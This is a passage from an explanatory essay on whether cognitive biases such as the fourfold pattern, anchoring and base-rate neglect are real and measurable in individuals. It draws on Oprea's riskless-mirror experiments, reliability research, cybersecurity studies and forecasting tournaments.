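The fourfold pattern nevertheless appeared in the mirrors, about 97% as strongly as in the lotteries. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, was about 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. People who showed these patterns more strongly in lotteries also tended to show them more strongly in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed the patterns in lotteries alone, which is the result we would expect if a taste for or against risk caused them.

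Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from complexity, meaning the effort or difficulty of working out what something is worth. He argued that people use a shortcut to avoid that effort, so their answers should not guide policies meant to respect their preferences. Making the arithmetic easier made little difference. Changing how participants stated their valuations had about four times as much effect as removing the risk. Among students playing for much higher stakes, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both the lotteries and their riskless mirrors, and it was 82% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

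### Who had understood the boxes?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025, and Simonsohn summarised their critique on the research methods blog Data Colada. Before the valuations, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about how a lottery paid and four about how a mirror paid, and 75% of them got at least one wrong. Among the 25% who answered all eight correctly, the median valuation of the mirrors was at or near their exact worth, while that of the lotteries followed prospect theory.

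The critics also looked for incoherent valuations, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance. They found these in 21% of Oprea's participants, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% still gave incoherent valuations.

Simonsohn proposed two causes. Some participants probably thought the mirrors were lotteries. Others answered carelessly, which moved their valuations towards the middle of the price list and produced the fourfold pattern in both versions. Carelessness could also explain the correlation of 0.62, since people who drift towards the middle in one task will probably do so in the other.

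In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the critics had both dropped most of the participants and switched from means to medians. If they had kept the means, even the participants who made no comprehension errors would have shown the fourfold pattern in mirrors, and the correlation between the two versions would have remained about as strong. He added that about three-quarters of the valuations that differed from the exact worth did so in the direction prospect theory predicts.

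Oprea also objected to treating every comprehension error as confusion. The questions were meant to teach, and participants had to correct each mistake before they could continue. Error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first question to the last. People who made more errors also showed stronger patterns in the lotteries, as one would expect if the errors reflected low effort rather than a specific misunderstanding of mirrors.

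Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defended the medians, which Oprea had called unstable. When the critics repeatedly resampled the data, the median did not change for most of the individual mirrors. Few people gave valuations close to the mean, only about 3% for the mirror with ten full boxes. Simonsohn thought the share of people who behave as a theory predicts was more informative than either the median or the mean.

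Both descriptions of the data can be right, because most of the participants who understood the task valued mirrors correctly, while a minority made large errors, mostly in one direction. The direction is weak evidence of a shortcut, though. When the correct value is $2.50 on a scale from $0 to $25, 90% of the scale lies above it, so random answers would usually be too high. Across the fourfold gambles, random answers would fall on prospect theory's side between 75% and 90% of the time, at least as often as the errors Oprea observed did.

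Oprea largely accepts this, and counts drifting towards the middle among the shortcuts he set out to study. So what he calls complexity is close to what his critics call measurement error, and he suspects that much of the disagreement is about words. But they also disagree about how confusing his experiment was. The critics think it was far more confusing than earlier ones, and that its errors therefore can't explain the earlier results. Their figures on incoherent valuations support this view. Oprea put off a full answer, but noted that a similar experiment by Ferdinand Vieider had few incoherent answers and reached much the same findings.

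### If the pattern does appear without risk

Peter Wakker, an economist who has written a textbook on prospect theory, raises a separate objection in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025). He accepts that people can show the fourfold pattern in riskless tasks but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general features of perception, such as how people respond to changes in brightness or temperature, and said that it leads to "normatively unacceptable consequences". On this reading, they would have expected the same errors in tasks without risk.

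Wakker traces the misunderstanding partly to the word "preference". Economists usually use it for whatever people choose, sensible or not, but Oprea reserves it for what would serve a person's interests, as he explains in a footnote. So when he writes that the behaviour doesn't reflect true risk preferences, many readers think he has refuted prospect theory as a description of choices.

Wakker seems right that probability weighting could describe people's valuations accurately even if its cause is difficulty with numbers. Some theorists now derive probability weighting from noise. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025), for example, treats the distortion as a result of how people represent probabilities. But Wakker's argument doesn't apply to a pattern that comes from people clicking near the middle of a list, because that pattern should change when the experimenter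 changes the list.

### Checking what people saw at each choice

Oprea and his critics had to infer participants' later beliefs from a quiz. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) measured such beliefs directly in some of their experiments. The experiments included more than 4,000 people in total and used simple choices between two options instead of price lists. The patterns they studied included a preference for a sure amount over a gamble of about the same average value, and the common ratio effect, in which people become more willing to gamble when the chances of winning in both options shrink by the same factor.

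In the riskless versions, the payment was certain, but participants had to work it out from a formula, such as 50% of $30. For each choice, they filled in a table with the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and what it paid. In 12% of the riskless tasks, the table showed that the participant thought the payment was uncertain.

| | Chose the "safe" option | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
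| Risky tasks | 74% | 15 points |
| Riskless tasks, understood as riskless | 53% | 4 points |
| Riskless tasks, mistaken for risky | 71% | 23 points |

Someone who always took the better riskless payment would have chosen the "safe" option half the time. The risk-like patterns therefore came mostly from people who believed they were taking risks.

People who misread a task may differ from others in many ways, so the table alone can't establish the cause. Another experiment copied Oprea's format more closely, with two groups of 600. One group got clearer instructions and a reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk. In the first block of tasks, the "safe" share in riskless choices was 60% without this help and 53% with it. The share in risky choices hardly changed, from 78% without the help to 76% with it.

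Bernheim and colleagues also tested Oprea's replies. If comprehension errors only reflected low effort, people who made them should show stronger patterns in risky tasks too. In the Bernheim experiments, these people showed slightly weaker patterns, unlike in Oprea's data. And if correcting the errors had cured the confusion, the errors should not have predicted later misunderstandings, but they did.

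A small effect of complexity remained. In one experiment, some payments appeared as numbers and others as formulas. When option B was worth more, 93% of people chose it if only option A required a calculation, compared with 84% if only B did. People seem to value an option less when they have to calculate its worth. This fits *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026), in which a dislike of complexity is one component of risk aversion. In these experiments, however, the effect was much too small to explain people's choices under risk.

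These results make Oprea's broad conclusion hard to defend, but they don't settle the question about price lists. Bernheim and colleagues did not test the fourfold pattern. Wu tested it with simple choices and found that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones in lotteries, but not in mirrors. According to Oprea, Vieider found almost no difference between choices over lotteries and mirrors. Simonsohn himself agrees that earlier researchers gave too little attention to measurement error.

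### Telling a shortcut from a slip

An experiment can separate a preference or heuristic from careless answering only if the two would produce different results. If people price a 10% chance of $25 on a list from $0 to $25, both would raise the average price above the gamble's expected value of $2.50. On a list from $0 to $5, random answers would average exactly that amount. An experimenter could also offer a choice between the gamble and a sure $2.50. Careless answers would move the split closer to 50:50, so they couldn't explain a clear majority for the gamble.

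Neither change deals with mistakes in the estimate behind the answer. If people misread their memories as Costello and Watts suppose, they really believe that rare events are more common than they are and will choose accordingly. Asking the same question repeatedly helps, because it shows how much a person's answers vary and where on the scale they vary most.

Misunderstanding needs a different check. A version of the task in which the supposed preference can't operate, like Oprea's mirrors, is useful only if participants notice the difference, and a quiz at the start is weak evidence that they still notice it 20 choices later. Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem, because their doubt may come from the risk in the option rather than confusion about the task. When Bernheim and colleagues asked why participants were less than certain about a risky choice, the top-rated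 reason in half of the cases was that the option they had chosen was risky.

Removing everyone who fails a check also has a drawback, because those who remain are probably more careful and better with numbers than most people. Where possible, it is better to give clearer instructions to a random half of the participants and see whether the bias shrinks.

The disease problem largely meets these standards. It offers two options, so careless answers would shrink the gap between the frames rather than create it, although some people may still misread "200 people will be saved". Careless answers could more easily explain conservatism, because Edwards asked for probabilities and the correct answers were often near the end of the scale. He could have shown people eight red chips and four blue ones, then let them choose between winning a prize if the bag was the mostly red one and a 90% chance of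 the same prize. Betting on the bag is better, because it has a 97% chance of winning. If most people had chosen the 90% chance, careless answering could not have been the reason.

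## Whether the same person shows the same bias twice

To find out whether a bias is a trait that distinguishes one person from another, researchers also have to ask people the same kind of question more than once. Psychologists call a score reliable if it ranks people in much the same order on different questions or different days. Reliability normally runs from 0, where the ranking is due to chance, to 1, where it never changes. A common minimum for research is .70.

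### Large effects without stable differences

Suppose four people take two tests of anchoring, A and B, and repeat both a month later. Each score measures how far a person's estimate moved towards the anchor, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (all the way).

| | Test A | Test A again | Test B | Test B again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 52 | 49 | 22 | 19 |
| Ben | 48 | 53 | 38 | 43 |
| Carla | 48 | 47 | 58 | 57 |
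| Dev | 52 | 51 | 82 | 81 |

Every column averages 50, and error never shifts a score by more than three points. In test B the four people's true scores differ, so they keep their order and the two sets of scores correlate at .99. In test A all four have a true score of 50, so only error separates them and the correlation is zero. Test A would still make the more impressive experiment, because its average is about 20 times the standard deviation of the scores, compared with about twice in test B.

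This follows from the definition of reliability, where variance is the square of the standard deviation:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of error)

A task's reliability depends on the ratio of true differences between people to measurement error. When people are nearly alike, even slight error outweighs those differences, but an average effect is easy to detect. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) argue in *The reliability paradox* that experimenters have favoured tasks on which people differ little, and that these tasks are therefore poor at telling people apart. A large effect doesn't guarantee low reliability, though. Krajcsi (2026) explains in *Reliability and statistical power* that the chance of detecting an effect depends on the sum of true differences and error, not their ratio, so it can't be worked out from reliability, or reliability from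 it.

Hedge and colleagues gave students seven well-known tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the Stroop task, people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. Almost every laboratory finds this effect, but its reliability was only .60 in one group and .66 in another. People also respond faster to a large letter than to the small letters that make it up. That effect was highly robust, but its reliability was zero. The students' answers to an impulsivity questionnaire had reliabilities between .70 and .91, so the students were not simply erratic.

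These tasks measure reaction times rather than judgement biases, and better design can make them more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned versions that gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials. Running that many trials would be harder for judgement biases, because few people would answer 100 questions about rivers and mountains.

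### One person's anchoring score

Because ordinary anchoring experiments compare two groups, researchers need another way to score a single person. One common score divides the distance from the anchor to the estimate by the distance from the anchor to the truth. For example, the Zugspitze, a German mountain, is 2,962 metres high. Someone who sees an anchor of 1,646 metres and answers 2,500 has covered 854 of the 1,316 metres, for a score of .65. A score of 0 means repeating the anchor, and 1 means giving the true height. Anyone who knows a lot about mountains will therefore look resistant to anchoring.

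In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) calculated scores for susceptibility to anchoring from 41 studies with 9,825 participants. On average, participants' scores on one question correlated with their scores on another at only .14.

A test can still be reliable if it has enough questions, because errors on different questions tend to cancel out while whatever the questions share adds up. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test with k questions that correlate with each other at r on average:

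reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

The median study asked six questions. With an average correlation of .137 between questions, that gives a reliability of about .49, so roughly half of the variation in people's scores is error. A reliability of .80 would take about 25 questions, though the 95% confidence interval for the average correlation implies a range from about 16 to 47.

Many studies have used far fewer to test whether anchoring goes with intelligence or personality, and their results conflict. Low reliability may be why, because it shrinks correlations:

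observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

An anchoring score based on two questions has a reliability of about .24. If the true correlation between anchoring and some trait were .50, researchers would find a correlation of only about .25, even if they measured the trait perfectly.

A few studies had much more consistent scores, but Röseler and colleagues doubt that those scores measured anchoring. In some of these studies, each participant saw only high anchors or only low ones. Someone who tends to give large numbers will then stay close to every high anchor and seem very susceptible to anchoring. The highest correlation between questions, .93, came from a study in which people priced three hotels at once after seeing a single anchor.

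Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, designed a test to avoid these problems. They asked 78 people 18 questions on subjects such as polar bears, football pitches and the moon's orbit, and gave each person nine high anchors and nine low ones. After they dropped one question because of a mistake in its units, 14 of the remaining 17 showed significant anchoring, with d between 0.60 and 1.67, even though they had told participants about anchoring beforehand and asked them to resist it. But individual scores had little or no reliability. Of four ways to calculate them, three gave negative reliabilities, which Weber and Röseler set to zero, and the fourth gave .15.

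If these questions had correlated at .137, a test of 17 would have had a reliability of .73. A reliability of .15 implies an average correlation of about .01. The variety of topics probably explains some of the difference. When all the questions are about the lengths of rivers, people who know a lot about rivers do well on all of them, so scores on different questions correlate whether or not people have a general tendency to anchor.

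The sample was small, and on each question some people saw a high anchor and others a low one, which can distort the correlations between scores. Still, chance alone is unlikely to have reduced .73 to .15.

### When the anchor works like advice

Researchers get more consistent anchoring scores if they first ask for an estimate without an anchor. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) describes a version of this method. Someone might guess that 1,000 babies are born in France each day. The computer multiplies the guess by a preset factor, such as 1.8, and asks whether the true number is higher or lower than 1,800. If the person then answers 1,200, they have moved by 200 of the 800 between their first guess and the anchor, which gives a score of .25. Twelve such questions gave a reliability of .68, and Predrag Teovanović and colleagues had earlier got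 .77 with 24.

Some of this comes from the length of the tests. The Spearman–Brown formula gives average correlations between questions of only about .15 and .12, no higher than in ordinary anchoring studies. But Berthet's 12 questions still produced far more reliable scores than Weber and Röseler's 17.

A person's first guess is also an anchor. Berthet's participants moved only 13% of the way to the new number on average, whereas the anchoring index in Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment averaged 49%. Someone who dislikes changing an answer will get a low score even if the same number would have strongly influenced a fresh estimate. Röseler and colleagues left advice-taking studies out of their analysis for this reason. The score may well measure a stable trait, such as how much weight people give to outside information over their own opinion, but anchoring theories describe a different trait.

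### Swapping one version for another

If base-rate neglect is a trait, the choice of base-rate question shouldn't matter much. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) tested this in two studies in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*. In the first, 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian students, took one of two new questionnaires on 13 biases. The wording differed, but every question had a business setting and four possible answers. About half of the participants given one version of the anchoring question showed the bias, compared with only a quarter of those given the other.

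The new questions might have been at fault, so the second study used three published versions of each task. Each of the 527 participants saw one version. The table shows the share who avoided the error.

| Task | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size (small samples vary more) | 28% | 17% | 82% |
| Sunk costs | 62% | 75% | 30% |
| Conjunction fallacy | 34% | 10% | 25% |
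| Base-rate neglect | 39% | 46% | 59% |
| Framing | 74% | 77% | 53% |
| Gambler's fallacy | 86% | 89% | 93% |

Only the gambler's fallacy questions were about equally hard. A difference in difficulty doesn't prove that two versions measure different things, since an easy arithmetic test and a hard one can rank pupils in the same order. Because each person saw only one version, Aczel and colleagues couldn't check whether the people who failed one would also fail another.

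Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three short problems whose obvious answers are wrong. People with higher CRT scores tended to do worse on the second version of the sample-size question (a correlation of −.34), but CRT scores were almost uncorrelated with success on the other two versions. This pattern is hard to explain if all three versions measure the same trait.

Total scores across biases also had low reliability: .37 and .23 for the two questionnaires in the first study, and no more than .16 in the second.

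Scoring adds another problem, because a wrong answer may not show the bias the question is meant to measure. In an example from Aczel and colleagues, Lori has just won three times in a row on a slot machine that pays out one time in ten. Someone who thinks she is now less likely than usual to win is committing the gambler's fallacy, while someone who thinks she is on a lucky streak is making the opposite mistake. One published questionnaire scored both answers the same.

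### Which biases researchers can measure

Berthet tried to find or build a reliable test for each of several biases. The first study had 157 French students. Berthet then revised the weaker tests in two later studies of about 100 people each.

| Bias | First reliability | Revised reliability | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | .15 | .74 | More problems, with different stories for gains and losses |
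| Overconfidence | .36 | .81 | Reasoning puzzles instead of general knowledge |
| Outcome bias (judging a decision by its result) | .57 | .85 | 24 scenarios instead of 10 |
| Hindsight bias | .45 | .62 | 15 items instead of 10 |
| Sunk costs | .35 | .08 | New scenarios |
| Base-rate neglect | .70 | not revised | |

Low reliability is sometimes a fault of the test that researchers can fix. It is less certain that the improved scores measure framing bias, because all participants answered the gain problems at the start of the session and the loss problems at the end. Anyone who became more willing to gamble over the session would get a higher framing score, even if the framing itself had no effect on them.

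The base-rate test is more clearly at fault, because it can count a correct answer as biased. In one question, a person chosen at random from 996 women and four men studies engineering and likes driving around with friends, beer and loud music. Participants judge how likely the person is to be a man, and Berthet counted any answer above 0.4% as neglect of the base rate. But if that description fits men ten times as often as women, Bayes' rule gives about 4%. The score is consistent partly because it separates people who repeat the base rate from people who give the description any weight.

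A later review by Berthet and de Gardelle (2023), *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, found tests of individual differences for 41 biases in 108 studies. Of the 78 studies that asked several questions about a bias, only 14 reported how reliable the scores were. Most of the reported reliabilities were above .70, with framing and sunk costs the main exceptions. That is better than the anchoring results suggest, although researchers may be more willing to report a reliability when it is high. For 11 of the biases, including loss aversion, researchers had used only a single question, so nobody could calculate how well a person's answers agreed.

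### Stable scores that may not be biases

The best evidence for stable differences between people comes from tests that cover more than one bias. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff published the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery in 2007. It tests resistance to framing and sunk costs, how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, and skills such as applying a decision rule correctly. The reliabilities of its parts ranged from .54 to .77, and when people took it twice, their scores correlated at about .50. Parker and colleagues later found that scores on a youth version at age 19 correlated with scores on the adult version 11 years later.

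Scores on the CRT are more stable still. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think at once of 10 cents for the ball, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. In *Performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test is stable across time*, Stagnaro, Pennycook and Rand (2018) compared the first and last scores of 3,302 people who had taken the test at least twice in their laboratory's online studies. The scores correlated at .81, and at .76 among the quarter of people with the longest gaps between tests, which averaged almost three years.

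This is far higher than anything in the anchoring research, but the two figures measure different things. The .14 for anchoring measures agreement between different questions. The CRT participants answered the same three questions each time, so anyone who remembered an answer, right or wrong, would look stable. Their scores did improve with practice, but only by about 0.14 of a question for each earlier attempt. Even without a memory problem, one session may not be enough to identify a trait. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports tests of over 250 people across several days and concludes that researchers may need data from more than one session.

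It is also unclear what the stable scores measure. Stagnaro and colleagues describe the CRT as a set of maths problems with tempting wrong answers. A low scorer may not have stopped to check, or may have checked and got the algebra wrong. Either weakness would make someone worse at many bias questions, especially those that involve probabilities, even without a specific bias towards anchors or away from base rates. Only three of the six tasks in the usual form of the competence battery test biases, so a stable total could come largely from skill with numbers and rules.

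Scores on different biases usually don't correlate well, though they should if a general weakness were behind most biases. Berthet describes a study by Maggie Toplak and colleagues in which a total score from 15 classic tasks had a reliability of .48, which implies an average correlation of about .06 between tasks. In Berthet's own first study, no two biases correlated above .22.

In Berthet's second study, the correlations between tests of framing, overconfidence and outcome bias were −.10, .06 and .08. Unreliable tests can hide a stronger connection, but that can't easily explain these results, because all three tests had reliabilities above .70. The sample of 104 people was large enough to reveal a strong connection, though it could have missed a modest one.

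Some studies do find a single general factor, a common dimension on which people differ across all the tasks. Berthet and de Gardelle mention three, including the one that introduced the competence battery. But when Berthet and colleagues added four bias tasks to the battery in 2022, they no longer found a general factor. This suggests that the original result depended on the choice of tasks.

Numeracy and reflection don't fully explain bias scores either. The scores correlate only moderately with cognitive ability, and a good part of their consistency is specific to one kind of task. To show that the unexplained part is a bias, researchers could give several quite different versions of one task to people with equal numeracy and CRT scores, and see whether the same people do badly on all of them. Aczel and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that they would for sunk costs or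 sample size.

### From questionnaires to behaviour

A bias score might still be useful if it predicted what people do outside the questionnaire. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found that people with better scores on their test battery reported fewer bad outcomes in life, including minor ones such as returning a rented film unwatched, even after accounting for cognitive ability. In 2022, however, Nikola Erceg and colleagues found no evidence that scores on bias tasks predicted such outcomes, job satisfaction, or acquaintances' ratings of people's decision-making. Personality traits, particularly conscientiousness and emotional stability, were better predictors. These studies relied mostly on people's own reports.

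The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has paid for more direct tests. Its ReSCIND programme tries to slow down hackers by exploiting their biases. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists studies of security professionals, students and members of the public, many of whom answered standard bias questions and then attacked a simulated network.

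Gonzalez, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *General Cyber CogVuln Study (PsyCCDef)*, gave 420 people who knew some cybersecurity both standard bias questions and versions rewritten as hacking decisions. They judged that 81% of the biases carried over to the hacking decisions. This is good evidence that the average effects persist when the scenario changes, but it doesn't show that the same people were biased in both settings. The biases mostly did not correlate significantly with participants' descriptions of themselves.

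In another project, students and security experts did a hacking exercise as well as the standard questions. IARPA's *CASPAR Stage 1 HSR, Bronze Tier Surveys (Canonical Methods)* reports that the two kinds of measurement agreed "within 1.5 standard deviations" in nearly all cases. This criterion is lenient, because if it applied to individuals, about 71% of them would meet it by chance even if the two scores were unrelated and followed bell curves. The questionnaire also includes the engineer problem and counts any answer above the 30% base rate as neglect, even though the sketch is some evidence that the man is an engineer.

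In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) compared the questionnaire scores of 33 professionals with the techniques each used over two days of attacks. Those with better CRT scores scanned the network less and moved between machines more. The framing results are hard to interpret, because people who resisted positive framing scanned more and people who resisted negative framing scanned less, even though the two scores correlated at .74. When two predictors overlap that much, a model can easily give them opposite signs by accident.

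The reported standard errors were also too small, because the counts of techniques varied much more than the model assumed. Kim and colleagues say such variation has the opposite effect. A rough correction nearly doubles the standard errors, leaving none of the 12 individual associations significant. The overall results for the CRT and for resistance to positive framing would remain significant, but they concern which techniques attackers prefer. They don't show that someone who resists framing on a questionnaire also resists it during an attack.

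In *CIRCE Study 3*, Guarino, Bhat and colleagues (2025) planned a test of this kind for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. They told 34 experienced attackers what sort of files to steal, disguised the real files, and left decoys that looked right. The attackers went after the decoys and took fewer of the real files. The way they searched also predicted how much the decoys affected them. The researchers intended to check whether a standard questionnaire would have predicted this too, but their published summary gives no result.

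A statistically significant correlation would have been difficult to get, because with 34 people it has to exceed about .34. Berthet's questionnaire, which the study used, had a reliability of .68. If the measure of behaviour had a reliability of .50 and the true correlation was also .50, the expected observed correlation would be about .29, and it would fall short of significance more often than not.

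## Forecasters: whether bias labels predict their errors

Forecasting tournaments are a better test of what bias scores predict, because each participant estimates the probabilities of dozens of real events and the outcomes later become known. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a tournament in which thousands of people answered questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, competed in it and ran experiments on its own forecasters. Each year the team named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and had them work together the following year.

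The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters' errors into three parts in *Bias, Information, Noise*. They illustrate the parts with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25%. One who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts also average 25%, but they vary because the forecaster has some information.

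A biased forecaster might think the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and so put the chance of two heads at 36% instead of 25%. A noisy forecaster might see a toss from another game and mistake it for the first toss of this one. That forecaster says either 50% or 0%, which averages to the correct 25%, but the variation is unrelated to the outcome.

For real events, the model replaces the coins with a total of all the evidence, past and future, that bears on a question. The event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect reading of this total, and both follow bell curves:

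total: mean m, variance 1

reading: mean m + bias, variance information + noise

forecast = Φ(reading ÷ √(1 − information))

Information, which runs from 0 to 1, is the covariance between the reading and the total, a measure of how much they move together. Noise is the rest of the variance in the reading. The function Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(−0.84) is 20%. The formula assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because they would correct for any they knew about.

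Satopää and colleagues applied the model to yes-or-no questions from the tournament, using forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. They arranged the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and about a fifth of the questions resolved "yes". Bias in this analysis therefore means overestimating or underestimating the chance of change.

Under these formulas, a group's average forecast is Φ((m + bias) ÷ √(1 + noise)). For untrained individuals, one comparison gave an m of −0.84, a bias of 0.36 and noise of 1.02. Their average forecast is then 37%, although the base rate of change is 20%. Almost half of this gap, which looks like base-rate neglect, would remain without any bias. The average would still be 28%, because noise pulls low probabilities towards 50%. For superforecasters, the same formula gives an average of 21%.

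### What made superforecasters better

The table shows how much changing each component to the second group's level would improve the first group's Brier score. The gain from changing one component depends on the levels of the other two, so Satopää and colleagues averaged the gains over all six orders in which the three could change.

| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
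|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Untrained and trained teams | 0.18, 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.19, 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.14, 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Untrained individuals and superforecasters | 0.19, 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Lower noise accounts for half of the modelled difference between superforecasters and untrained individuals, and for nearly all of the benefit of training individuals. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), the same four researchers found that averaging several people's forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise.

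The exact percentages are uncertain. The model's estimates for untrained individuals imply a Brier score of about 0.25, no better than always saying 50%, but their actual score was 0.19. The project also chose superforecasters for their accuracy, and very noisy forecasters were unlikely to qualify, so some difference in noise was inevitable. The comparisons of trained and untrained people give better evidence about causes because the project assigned training at random.

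### Named biases can look like noise

In this model, "bias" means only a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low, so these results don't show that named biases are unimportant. Satopää and colleagues follow Gigerenzer in treating overconfidence as noise. An overconfident person gives forecasts that are too close to 0% or 100%, which need not shift the average.

Anchoring could also show up as noise. Suppose two events each have a 30% chance, and a forecaster has just read 10% in an article about one and 50% in an article about the other. If the forecaster moves halfway from 30% to each number, the forecasts will be 20% and 40%. They average 30%, so there is no overall bias. But anyone who knew what the forecaster had read could have predicted both errors. The label "anchoring" helps predict these errors only for someone who knows the anchors, and tournament researchers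 rarely do.

Base-rate neglect could appear as bias, because people who forget how rarely things change will overestimate the probability of change. It could also appear as noise, because people who replace the base rate with whatever detail seems most striking may be too high on one question and too low on the next.

Some errors have no obvious connection with any classic bias. About ten days before questions closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams, putting too little probability on change. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters wanted to win. A forecaster who believes an event has a 5% chance can report 0.5% and usually score slightly better, but will score much worse if the event happens. That risk may be worth taking for a competitor who cares only about finishing first. If so, knowing the tournament's rules would help predict this error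 more than a bias questionnaire would.

### Giving forecasters the laboratory tasks

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, tested whether superforecasters also do better on laboratory problems. They compared superforecasters with less accurate forecasters from the same tournament and with undergraduates with no forecasting experience. One survey had 340 participants and another, six months later, had 343. Some people took both.

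Two tasks concerned medical tests. People show congruence bias if they choose a test because it is likely to confirm the diagnosis they favour, even though another test would tell them more. They show information bias if they order a test whose result can't improve the choice of treatment. Participants also solved five Bayesian problems, two of which are in the table.

| Task | Superforecasters | Other forecasters | Undergraduates |
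|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided congruence bias | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Avoided information bias | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Solved the breast cancer problem | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Solved the HIV problem | 78% | 49% | 44% |

In the breast cancer problem, 1% of women have the disease, a scan detects 80% of cases, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. The chance that a woman who tests positive has the disease is about 8%. Superforecasters did much better than the other groups, but 60% of them still got it wrong, and their wrong answers were on average about as far off as those in the other groups. Superforecasters did better on the HIV problem, which gave counts of people rather than percentages.

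Most superforecasters failed a standard test of base-rate reasoning, even though as a group they were nearly right about how often the world changes. A forecaster can look up how often something happens and adjust for the particular case without being able to do the exact calculation, so it is risky to predict a person's forecasts from one textbook problem. Still, the differences between the groups suggest some connection between the two.

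Mellers and colleagues combined the tasks into one score for each survey, which correlated .46 and .60 with being a superforecaster. Correcting for measurement error raised the correlations to .73 and .84, which implies that the scores had reliabilities of only about .40 and .51. The corrected figures therefore estimate how well a test without measurement error might predict who is a superforecaster, rather than how well these tasks do. The scores also measured more than resistance to bias, because they partly reflected how people interpreted phrases such as "almost certain".

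Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because superforecasters had worked in elite teams, while the comparison forecasters had worked alone without training. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that training, teamwork, deliberation time, frequent updating, cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness were all associated with greater accuracy in the tournament. Any of these might also have helped superforecasters with the laboratory tasks.

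### Which tests predict accuracy

Mark Himmelstein and colleagues wanted to find good forecasters without waiting months for a tournament to finish. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes their one-hour test, which explained 75% of the variance in forecasting accuracy. Bayesian reasoning and sensitivity to base rates both helped predict accuracy, even after controlling for general intelligence. This is the best evidence here that skills related to a classic bias matter in real forecasting.

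However, the test also includes real forecasting questions, so the 75% does not come from cognitive tasks alone. According to a newsletter article also called *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, published in *Telling the Future*, an earlier version of the test explained more than 60% of the variance, and the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40%.

Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, used the same project's data to see which cognitive tasks were most useful. Participants, in samples of 170 and 1,194 people, forecast quantities that change over time in economics, politics and entertainment. Performance across the cognitive tasks correlated at about .7 with forecasting accuracy.

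One of the most useful tasks measured denominator neglect, in which people treat 9 in 100 as a better chance than 1 in 10 because nine is more than one. Scores on the two short versions of this task correlated at .82 with each other and at more than .5 with forecasting accuracy. Resistance to framing was among the least useful.

The denominator task may mostly measure skill with numbers, so its success is not clear evidence for a specific bias. Its scores correlated between .56 and .66 with scores on the CRT, visual puzzles and number series, and recognizing that 9 in 100 is less than 1 in 10 requires comparing fractions. Merkle and colleagues also judged tasks by how well they measured one general ability shared by the whole set. They point out that a task with a low rating could still measure something narrower that matters in forecasting.

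In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) collected results from other forecasting projects. The table gives the size of each correlation with accuracy, without its sign.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
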